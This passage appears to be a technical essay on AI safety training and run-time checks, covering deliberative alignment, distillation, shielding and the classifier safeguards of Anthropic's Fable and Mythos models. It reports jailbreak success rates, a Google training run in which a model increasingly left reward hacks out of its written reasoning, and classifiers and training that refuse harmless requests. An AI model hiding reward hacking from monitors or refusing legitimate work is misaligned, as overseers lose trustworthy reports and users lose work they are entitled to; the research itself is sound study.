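Both methods were perfect on stated aims, so a developer who tested only those would have missed their failures on inferred aims. There, 18% of the SafePATH model's responses and 45% of the STAR-1 model's were still unsafe. Part of the improvement appears to be a general reluctance to answer (see the last column). STAR-1 raised safety on inferred aims by about 21 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by about 35. Those requests come from XSTest and were written to resemble harmful ones on the surface, so everyday users would meet fewer refusals than these figures imply. Still, neither method improved both measures at once, as o1 had.

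### When more reasoning helps

Researchers can vary how long a reasoning model thinks without changing its weights, much as they can vary the number of search visits in a chess engine. A 2025 OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been trained against the attacks in the study. In many settings, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. The exceptions included requests where the rules were ambiguous, so an attacker could look for wording that the policy arguably allowed.

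Fu and colleagues also found a large effect. The next table shows results for GPT-oss-20b at three settings of reasoning effort, on inferred aims in texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Didn't recognize the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

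At low effort, the trained habit of consulting rules barely helped here. In most failures, the model put the pieces together but never identified the result as harmful, and longer reasoning mainly reduced failures of this kind. In the longest texts, the larger GPT-oss-120b improved from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. Without the extra text, it improved from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium, and high effort added one more point. Fu and colleagues suggest that piecing together the aim and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning, which would explain why the hardest cases gained most. They also caution that the effort setting could change other things, such as the model's style of answering.

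Other studies have found that reasoning can make a model less safe. Fu's team cites *SafeChain*, which found that long reasoning traces can lead a model toward complying with a harmful request, and two studies in which attackers used a model's reasoning to weaken its response to signs of danger.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be right. Suppose a model reaches a first verdict on a request and then reviews it several times. Each review corrects a wrong verdict with probability c and overturns a right one with probability f. If e is the chance that the current verdict is wrong, the chance after one more review is

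e′ = (1 − c)·e + f·(1 − e)

Suppose a model reviews its verdict repeatedly, and each review independently has probability c of correcting a wrong verdict and probability f of overturning a right one. After many reviews, the error rate settles at f/(c + f), whatever the first verdict was. If the first verdict is wrong 20% of the time, c is 60% and f is 5%, one review lowers the error rate to 12%, and further reviews bring it to about 8%. If the model catches only 10% of its mistakes on an unfamiliar kind of request, the error rate instead rises to 22% after one review and eventually to 33%. More reasoning therefore helps when it corrects more verdicts than it spoils. Real reviews aren't independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake each time, but this condition is probably about right.

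This fits the OpenAI results. When a rule is clear, the model has little reason to abandon a correct verdict, so f and the final error are both close to zero. A longer trace matters more when the rule is open to argument, because it gives the model more chances to find an argument for complying with the request.

It also suggests that reasoning does little for safety without training aimed at the rules. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes long traces, but its developers documented no safety training for it, and it did badly even when the harmful aim was stated. In Fu's longest texts, Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, was safe about 15% of the time when the aim had to be inferred, compared with 34% for GPT-4o mini, which answers directly, and 78% for GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because weaker models sometimes fail to work out the aim, which may make them look safer than they are. But a model that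 can reason won't necessarily use that ability to check its own conclusions.

### Does the written reasoning do the enforcing?

A model could reason carefully about policy in writing and still base its answer on something else. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much the reasoning trace determines the answer in four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five traces, then five answers from each trace. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

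Fixing the reasoning trace substantially reduced the variation in a prompt's scores in all four models. It was common for one trace to lead consistently to refusal and another, for the same prompt, to compliance. If the model had decided before it began to reason, different traces would have led to the same outcome. In GPT-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

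This is good evidence that what the model writes affects what it does, but weaker evidence that the argument in the trace causes the effect. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the trace often determined whether the model refused. For one prompt, the model refused in all 15 continuations when the opening described someone asking it for help with a crime. It complied almost every time when the opening described the model itself "trying to figure out" how someone might commit the crime. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, and neither mentions a rule. A second model distilled from the same teacher reacted in much the same way, so both probably inherited the association.

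GPT-oss-20b's verdict formed more gradually over the trace than the other model's, as one would expect if it were really deliberating. But Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts for this comparison where the outcome depended on the trace, and the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that deliberative alignment caused the difference.

When a model refuses a prompt in one reasoning trace and complies in another, a developer can sample several traces and select among the answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tests this on models that learned safety reasoning from stronger models. Some unsafe behavior remained after that training, and best-of-N selection reduced it further.

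How developers train a model's reasoning also affects how far they can trust it. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that in deliberative alignment, developers select reasoning traces for their content during fine-tuning but not during reinforcement learning. Rewarding a trace for sounding right could teach the model to produce suitable text while doing something else. Astral Codex Ten still considers the reasoning "load-bearing" in current models, because the models can't think as well without it.

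Google has since reported a case in which such pressure reached a model's written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model. In one small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task, was also applied to the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

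Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. Anyone monitoring only the language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the text probably caused the drop in mentions.

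Google's run concerned cheating on tasks, and nobody has shown that reasoning about safety policies would respond the same way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. If training penalizes a trace for containing a bad plan, the model can lower the penalty by abandoning the plan or by following it without writing it down. A developer who relies on written reasoning to enforce rules would do well to avoid such penalties, and to edit some traces occasionally to check that the answers change with them.

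## Training a fast policy to copy search or reasoning

A developer who gets good answers from search or long reasoning can train a policy to give the same answers directly. This is called *distillation*, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger process. The slow process runs only during training, so each user's request needs only a single ordinary response. But on an unfamiliar input, the policy has to answer without the evaluator or extra computation that produced the answers it learned from.

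### A search that teaches a network

Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the best-known version of this idea for board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call it *expert iteration*. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a network that learns to imitate it. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
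2. The expert searches from each position and records how strongly it favors each move.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those preferences.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its search, and the next round begins.

Search can find a strong move that the network would rarely play, but the result applies only to the position searched. Training the network to copy that move also improves its guesses in similar positions, which gives the next search a better starting point.

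Anthony and his coauthors tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their first expert was a search without a network. It judged moves by playing 10,000 simulated games, choosing moves at random beyond the part of the game it had already explored. After training on 400,000 of this expert's decisions, the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the expert. A new search guided by the network then beat the old search in 97% of games. With twice as many simulations, the old search would have won 56% of games against its original version.

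The training target also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned what share of the simulations went to each move. They failed to predict the chosen move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had learned which moves were nearly as good as the best one, so its mistakes did less harm. A developer who measures only how often a copy matches the search could therefore pick the weaker copy.

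The first 100,000 training positions came from games played by a search. The other 300,000 came from games played by the network, whose mistakes lead to positions the search would avoid. Using the search to choose the training moves for those positions reduces the distribution shift between training and use. Adding these 300,000 positions raised the network's rating by 120 Elo points, though some of that gain probably came from having four times as much data.

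AlphaZero trains in much the same way. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero's tree search as a step that improves the policy. The network then learns to predict the search's moves and the value of positions in AlphaZero's games. With this method, AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. The tests by Ruoss and colleagues showed that its network still plays far worse alone than with search. The Hex network caught up with a search that had no network, but AlphaZero's search uses the network being trained, so it improves whenever the network does.

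Search can find facts that the network didn't contain, because some lines of search reach the end of the game. But KataGo, which trained in a similar loop, still misjudged positions that self-play seldom produced.

### Copying best-of-N

The same loop works for language models, with best-of-N as the expert. To copy it, the developer needs the probability that best-of-N returns each response y. Let p≤(y) be the probability that one sample from the base policy scores no higher than y, and p<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different responses have the same score, p≤(y) − p<(y) equals π_ref(y), the base policy's probability of y.

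Best-of-N returns y when all N samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. The probability is therefore

π_BoN(y) = p≤(y)ᴺ − p<(y)ᴺ

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write this in an equivalent form that shows how best-of-N reweights the base policy:

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · p≤(y)^(N−1) · Σ (p<(y)/p≤(y))^(i−1), summing over i from 1 to N

The sum is between 1 and N, and is close to N when the samples are unlikely to repeat. In that case, with N = 16, a response better than 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median response keeps only 0.05% of its original probability.

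If we treat the sum as constant, π_BoN is a reward-tilted policy, with log p≤(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Copying best-of-16 is then almost the same as penalized RLHF with β = 1/15 and the logarithm of each response's rank in place of its raw score. Raising a response from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to this reward, while raising it from the median to the top adds 0.7. The objective therefore mostly rewards avoiding bad responses.

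Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF. Using ranks does keep a few inflated scores from having an outsized effect. But a response with invented citations that gets the top score also gets the top rank, so a policy that copied best-of-N perfectly would learn to produce such responses.

BOND trains the policy with a mixture of two losses. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-N, which teaches the policy to cover the full range of winning responses. The second scores the policy's own responses by rank and reinforces the good ones, which tends to concentrate the policy on a few kinds of response. In a summarization test with N = 8, an equal mixture brought the policy close to best-of-N as measured by both losses. Its responses also ranked about as high on reward as those of a policy trained with the second loss alone.

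Training with a large N takes a lot of compute, so BOND increases N in rounds. In each round, it trains the policy to imitate the best of two samples from a reference model, then uses the trained policy as the next reference. N doubles each round because the best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy has the same distribution as the best of four from the original model.

In the earlier citation example, 10% of answers are good and 0.1% fool the reward model. If the policy perfectly copies the higher-scoring of two samples in each round, the share of good answers rises to 19%, 34%, 57% and 80% over four rounds, and the policy then matches best-of-16. After ten rounds, it matches best-of-1,024, and 64% of its answers fool the reward model. Selection compounds even though each round compares only two samples, so the developer has to track the total across rounds.

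*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also fine-tunes a policy toward the best-of-N distribution. It calls BOND's rank estimates crude and treats the repeated best-of-2 rounds as a way to save training time.

On an unfamiliar prompt, best-of-16 still scores 16 answers to that prompt, while a policy trained to copy it relies on what it learned from other prompts. In Kirk's summarization experiment, the reward model generalized to news articles better than the policy did, so a copy would probably lose some of that advantage. If the reward model had generalized worse than the policy, the copy might have been safer, because an inaccurate score on a new article couldn't affect its answer.

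### Copying a prompt or a written policy

Developers can also distill instructions. Suppose the citation assistant follows two pages of rules, c, that the developer places before every request. She can save the answers the model gives with the rules in view, delete the rules from the examples, and fine-tune on what remains. This method, called context distillation, minimizes the average over training requests x of

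KL(π(·|c, x) ‖ π_θ(·|x))

where π is the original model and π_θ the one in training. The fine-tuned model should then answer as if the rules were still in the prompt. Deliberative alignment does this with a safety policy, and it copies the reasoning as well as the answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* gives two reasons for doing so. Putting a full policy in every prompt is slow, and the model may overlook the part that applies.

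The average includes only the training requests. If a rule covers retracted papers but no training request involves such a paper, the saved answers contain almost nothing about that rule, and the new model may never learn it. A model with the rules in its prompt at least has that rule available when such a request arrives.

### Copying answers without the reasoning

Distillation can remove the reasoning too. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat to immediately give the answers it would otherwise reach by writing intermediate text. They had the model answer prompts that had no answer labels using a slow method, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the same model on the final answers.

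They had no correct answers to check against, so they kept only the slow method's consistent answers. For some tasks, they sampled the slow method several times and kept the majority answer, dropping the prompt if there was no majority. For others, they changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering multiple-choice options, and dropped the prompt if the answer changed.

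This worked for several tasks, including ignoring biased or irrelevant text in a question and judging which of two responses is better. The slow method for judging, Branch-Solve-Merge, breaks the judgment into parts and combines the results. The model was trained on one collection of conversations, OASST2, and tested on another, MT-bench, which is a modest distribution shift. The table shows the rate of agreement with human judgments, averaged over eight categories of question.

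| Judge | Average agreement | Agreement on math questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct verdict | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 66.2% | 61.7% |
| Trained on its own direct verdicts | 60.7% | 54.7% |
| Trained on Branch-Solve-Merge verdicts | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.1% | 73.3% |

The copy beat its teacher in all eight categories. The filter may explain why, because it removes many of the verdicts that the teacher reached by chance. Training on direct verdicts helped far less, so most of the gain came from the slow method.

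The method failed on math word problems that need a chain of thought. Yu and colleagues mention another approach that removes the written steps gradually during training. It does much better than removing them all at once, but still worse than writing them out. A likely reason is that each step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, while a network has a fixed number of layers in which to produce an answer. Judging a response probably depends more on features the network can assess in parallel.

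The consistency filter also affects what the copy can do under distribution shift. It removes prompts on which the slow method gives inconsistent answers, and these are probably the harder ones. The copy is therefore trained on few hard prompts, even of a familiar kind.

A developer can also distill a language model's reasoning into code. *Program Distillation* (2026) produces executable programs that run without calling the model. People can read such a program, and it applies the same rules to every input, but it can't use the model to handle inputs that the rules don't cover.

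### Seven teachers and six students

The most detailed evidence on distilled safety reasoning comes from *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026). They paired seven open reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, used as teachers, with six smaller students of 0.5 to 14 billion. They followed the first stage of deliberative alignment, except that the teachers wrote the examples for the students and a safety classifier filtered them.

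Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. The next table shows how often one student, Llama 3.2 1B, gave harmful answers to three sets of attack prompts that weren't in the training data.

| Teacher's size | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (original student) | 21.0% | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.3% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
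| 7 billion | 21.9% | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion | 18.5% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| 14 billion | 30.6% | 44.1% | 35.1% |
| 32 billion | 25.1% | 25.6% | 28.1% |
| 70 billion | 37.4% | 47.3% | 45.0% |

This student became much less safe after learning from the largest teacher, but it is an extreme case. For the smallest student, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, learning from each of the same six teachers cut the success rate on WildJailbreak from 48.1% to between 11.6% and 16.4%.

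The teacher's size mattered more for general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 87% of grade-school math problems after learning from the 32-billion-parameter teacher, but only 44% after learning from the smallest teacher.

The trained student did not always repeat its unsafe answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each attack prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. They then fed each answer to both the trained student and the original student and compared the two networks' activations at the answer's last token. The activations were more similar for unsafe answers than for safe ones, so the researchers conclude that the unsafe behavior comes from the original model and survived the training.

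This shows a resemblance but doesn't establish a cause. A refusal after several sentences of safety reasoning is unlike anything the original student would write, while a compliant answer may be close to its usual output. The similarity score could reflect that difference in style.

It still works as an evaluator. Without using a reward model, the system samples eight answers and returns the one for which the two networks differ most. The table gives average changes relative to a single answer, across all teacher-student pairs. Negative numbers mean that attacks succeeded more often or that accuracy rose.

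| How the system picks one of eight answers | Drop in attack success: DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Loss of accuracy: math (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| Least like the original, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Least like the original, best layer | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.3% | −7.8% | −17.6% |

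Picking the student's most confident answer made attacks succeed far more often, so confidence was a poor guide to safety. The layer-12 row is a fairer estimate than the last row, which is an upper bound because the researchers chose the best layer for each model and benchmark after seeing the results.

Average losses in general ability were 7.6% and 11.4%, and some models lost much more. Those averages seem too large to call "minimal", as Pathmanathan and Huang do. With the 14-billion-parameter teacher, selection cut the success rate of DAN attacks on the largest student from 13.6% to 3.5%, but it also lowered the student's score on the knowledge test from 59.8% to 43.4%. Safety didn't always improve either. For one 7-billion-parameter student, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 25.0% to 34.7%.

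This is expected from a rule that favors any departure from the original model, since that model also supplied much of the student's knowledge. A developer could apply the rule only to requests that look harmful, but would then need a classifier that recognizes new kinds of harmful requests.

The remaining unsafe behavior also persisted after reinforcement learning, and selection still reduced attack success by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0% on the three benchmarks, with accuracy losses of 5.3% and 9.7%. The layer-12 rule had almost no effect on ordinary instruction-tuned models. The researchers think this suggests that distilling the reasoning may itself create the uncertainty that selection uses.

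Distilling the reasoning also protected against an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, though how much depended heavily on the student. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% against a 7-billion-parameter student, and from 88% to 68% against Llama 3.2 1B. Selection added at most two percentage points to these reductions.

### Whose wording the student learns

It is hard to tell from such a study why one teacher works better than another, because each teacher wrote its own examples and the filter removed different ones from each set. The successful teachers may have reasoned better, written in a style closer to the student's own, or had more examples left after filtering. The same classifier also filtered the training data and judged the results, so any kind of harm it misses would go undetected at both stages.

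Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, isolated one of these factors by keeping the student and the training prompts the same and changing the wording. They trained one copy of the student, a reasoning model called s1.1-7B, on the outside reasoning and answers, and another on a version the student had first rewritten in its own words. Where a rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task, they kept the original text.

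The reasoning tests covered math, science and general knowledge, all well outside the safety data. Before training, the student averaged 57.8% on these tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, outside wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, outside wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
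| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For two of the datasets, rewriting prevented more than half of the damage to reasoning, with little or no loss of average safety. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training a model on its own responses preserves more of its existing abilities. Training on the rewritten data still lowered the reasoning score by at least nine points. With DirectRefusal, the model trained on the rewritten data was also less safe on the WildJailbreak prompts than the one trained on the original data (91.2% against 98.8%).

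Rewriting could have made the examples longer and more varied, as well as changing their wording. DirectRefusal contains short, fixed reasoning, so a student trained on it may learn to stop thinking early. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples made the student refuse harmful requests, which supports the view of Wang and Qin's team that safety training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has.

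The best way to test what distillation preserves would be to run the slow teacher and its copy on the same unfamiliar inputs. Yu's team came close to this with its judging task, where the copy did better than the teacher on a new dataset. Pathmanathan and Huang compared students with one another on new attacks but checked the teachers only on the training prompts. Their results can show that distilled safety reasoning is uneven, but not how much of the teacher's safety the students lost on new attacks.

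### Training a policy for the search it will meet

A developer who plans to keep the search can instead train the policy to work well with it. RLHF usually makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-N with less to choose from. If the citation assistant will always draw 16 answers, getting at least one good answer matters more than the quality of a typical one.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, build this into the training loss. If p is the probability that one answer is right, the probability that at least one of N is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log p. Raising the logarithm of the second probability instead multiplies the ordinary gradient for each example by

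w = N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

With N = 16, this weight is 0.93 for a question the model gets right 1% of the time, 0.40 at 10%, and 0.0002 at 50%. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model may fail to solve in 16 attempts, and gives almost no weight to questions that it will nearly always solve at least once.

In a test on competition math problems with Mistral-7B, a small language model, training for at least one right answer in 64 attempts raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%, a difference small enough to be partly noise. In a similar test with reinforcement learning, training for at least one right answer in 16 attempts raised the share solved within 32 attempts from 35.8% to 40.0%.

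These figures assume that something can pick out the right answer once it appears. A program can often do that in math, but a reward model may choose wrongly, which would lose some of the gain. Majority voting needs no evaluator, and its best result with 64 samples was 26.2% against 23.9%, with standard errors of about two points.

The approach also worked outside language. In one protein-design task, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 7.26 points for a single design and 8.89 for the best of 32. A model trained for best-of-8 produced more varied designs, with a lower single-design average of 5.67 but a higher best-of-32 average of 9.94.

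Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, cover the case where a reward model is used to choose among responses. They prove that for any run-time procedure, ordinary penalized RLHF on some transformed reward gives the best policy to use with that procedure. In practice, they replace each reward score with its rank u among 100 responses from the base policy and apply a simple function to the rank.

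The function e^(10u), where u is a response's rank, worked well for best-of-4. Under this function, moving a response from rank 0.9 to 1.0 increases its reward about 148 times as much as moving it from 0.4 to 0.5. Training therefore mainly reinforces excellent responses, which suits best-of-4 because the search discards the poor ones.

An attacker can also run a search by sending the same harmful request many times and keeping the worst response. For that case, Balashankar and colleagues used −e^(−10u), which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest-ranked responses. With best-of-4, they improved win rates over the best existing methods by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarization. Against an attacker who keeps the worst response, the improvement was up to 5%. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

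Both teams tested their models on the kinds of prompts they had trained on. Under distribution shift, a policy trained to give varied answers might keep better coverage, which would help search if the evaluator is still good. If the evaluator fails, the e^(10u) reward looks riskier than BOND's logarithm because it gives the most weight to the top ranks, where responses that fool the evaluator end up. The version designed to withstand attackers seems better suited to preventing rare, serious harm, since it is meant to remove the worst responses from the policy itself and doesn't depend on a run-time evaluator to catch them.

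## Run-time checks around a trained policy

A developer can let a trained policy choose the outputs and add a check that steps in only when an output breaks a rule. The check is a kind of evaluator that only has to reject bad outputs, not find the best one. How well this works on unfamiliar inputs depends a lot on whether the check is an exact rule or another trained network.

### Shielding

The strongest guarantees come from *shielding*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden outcome. To build one, an engineer supplies a rule in a formal language and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule, whatever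 the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of those states.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of grid squares toward a ledge. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and then it moves that many squares. It falls if its distance d from the ledge reaches zero. A robot moving at speed v needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 squares to make this move and then brake to a stop, so the shield allows a speed v only if

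v(v + 1)/2 < d

The robot's policy was trained on open ground and always speeds up. The robot starts 10 squares from the ledge at speed 2. The shield replaces each unsafe choice with the highest safe speed.

| Step | Distance before | Policy's speed | Speed after shielding | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
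| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The robot stops one square short of the ledge, although its policy had never encountered one. Looking ahead matters because a speed of 4 at step 2 would have left the robot three squares from the ledge, apparently safe but unable to avoid falling on the next move even with full braking.

A shield can work with a policy that is already trained. In one version, the policy ranks its preferred actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action that wasn't on the list, so unlike best-of-N, it doesn't depend on coverage.

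Alshiekh and colleagues also give the example of a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 liters, up to 2 liters a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening the valve could add 6 liters before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 liters. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, since up to 3 liters could drain after it closes and before it can reopen.

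In the experiments, shielded agents followed the rules in grid worlds, a simple driving task, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. They did at least as well as unshielded agents and often learned faster. The agents trained and acted in the same environments, so only the proof supports shielding under distribution shift.

The shield has to stay on after training. If the agent gets the normal reward whenever the shield replaces an unsafe action, training doesn't discourage the agent from choosing that action. Penalizing the unsafe choice teaches the agent to avoid it, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy always will.

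Robotics engineers use a similar device, called a *safety filter*, for continuous commands such as motor speeds. One common design finds the command u closest to the policy's command that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(current state)

Here h measures the safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.2, a robot 5 meters from the wall can move at most 1 meter closer in one step, and a robot 1 meter away can move at most 20 centimeters closer. The margin can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. The filter has to predict the next state, so it needs a model of how the robot moves.

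### When the model of the environment is wrong

Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes fail at step 3. The robot keeps its speed of 3 and ends up one square from the ledge. It can slow only to 2 on the next move, so it falls, even though the shield's calculations were correct for a dry floor.

A shield may also stop working once the environment does something its model rules out. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to be correct in environments that match the model, so the agent wins the game when such an event occurs, and every action counts as safe from then on. But the event also proves that the model is wrong, so an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

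Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most shields assume that engineers know all the safety-relevant dynamics, which they seldom do. The paper's shield instead uses a set of possible transition probabilities and guarantees that the agent follows the safety rule with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst transition probabilities in the set.

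In the ledge example, suppose each attempt to brake fails independently with probability at most 10%. From step 3 onward, the robot in the table needs three successful attempts in a row, so in the worst case it falls 27% of the time. A shield that requires 99% safety would have to slow the robot earlier. If the robot is moving at speed 1 and starts to brake two squares from the ledge, it falls only if two attempts fail, which happens at most 1% of the time.

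Engineers can estimate the set of probabilities from sampled data, with a statistical guarantee that the set probably contains the true ones. But if the floor later gets wetter and braking fails 30% of the time, the same robot falls 9% of the time. The safety argument for shielding still depends on data about the environment, though not on the policy's training data.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

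The citation assistant's database lookup is close to an exact check, but nobody can write an exact test for most of what developers want from a language model. Developers instead use *classifiers*, which are networks trained to label a request or a response as allowed or forbidden.

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, differ mainly in their run-time checks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

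The safeguards outside the weights are clearest in the first version, released in June 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that prompts to Fable 5 pass through classifiers that either refuse them or hand them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reports that Anthropic reroutes higher-risk queries to a weaker model. For version 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one model. Version 5.2 probably works the same way.

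At launch, Fable 5 had other safeguards besides separate classifiers. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic could limit the model's abilities by changing the prompt, steering the network's internal activations, or adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic later changed these safeguards, according to the system card's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Fable and Mythos share whatever caution Anthropic trained into the underlying model, so comparing them shows what the extra checks add to training, but not how well the training or the checks would work alone.

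### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the first safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

A classifier's trigger rate, the share of requests it flags, doesn't measure how often it is wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones. The trigger rate is about 1%, and 99% of the flags are false alarms. If the classifier missed every harmful request, the trigger rate would still be about 1%.

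The same problem affects any report that a developer now blocks fewer requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to bar work with possible harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change was a large improvement for researchers whose harmless questions had been blocked. But in the example above, harmful requests make up only 1% of all flags, so an 85% cut could let through all of the harmful requests or none of them.

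Benchmarks better measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, because testers can run the same tasks with both configurations. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that activated on unrelated tasks. If the fallback model solved 50% of the diverted tasks and Mythos would have solved 80% of them (both figures are invented for illustration), the gap would mean that the safeguards diverted about 17% of all tasks. A check that rarely activates in ordinary use could therefore activate often on one kind of work.

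The policy could do the command-line tasks, but the check stopped it because of distribution shift in the evaluator. Command-line work probably looks more like hacking than most requests do, so a classifier that works well on average can make many more mistakes there.

A classifier also adds computation to every request it screens, though usually less than writing and scoring 16 full answers. Diverting a request to a second model adds the computation for that model's answer but may save the computation for the first model's answer, depending on when the classifier acts.

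### What gets past the checks

A check outside the weights is easier to repair. After a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic brought the model back on July 1 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks nearly all uses of that technique. Anthropic added the classifier within weeks, without replacing the underlying model.

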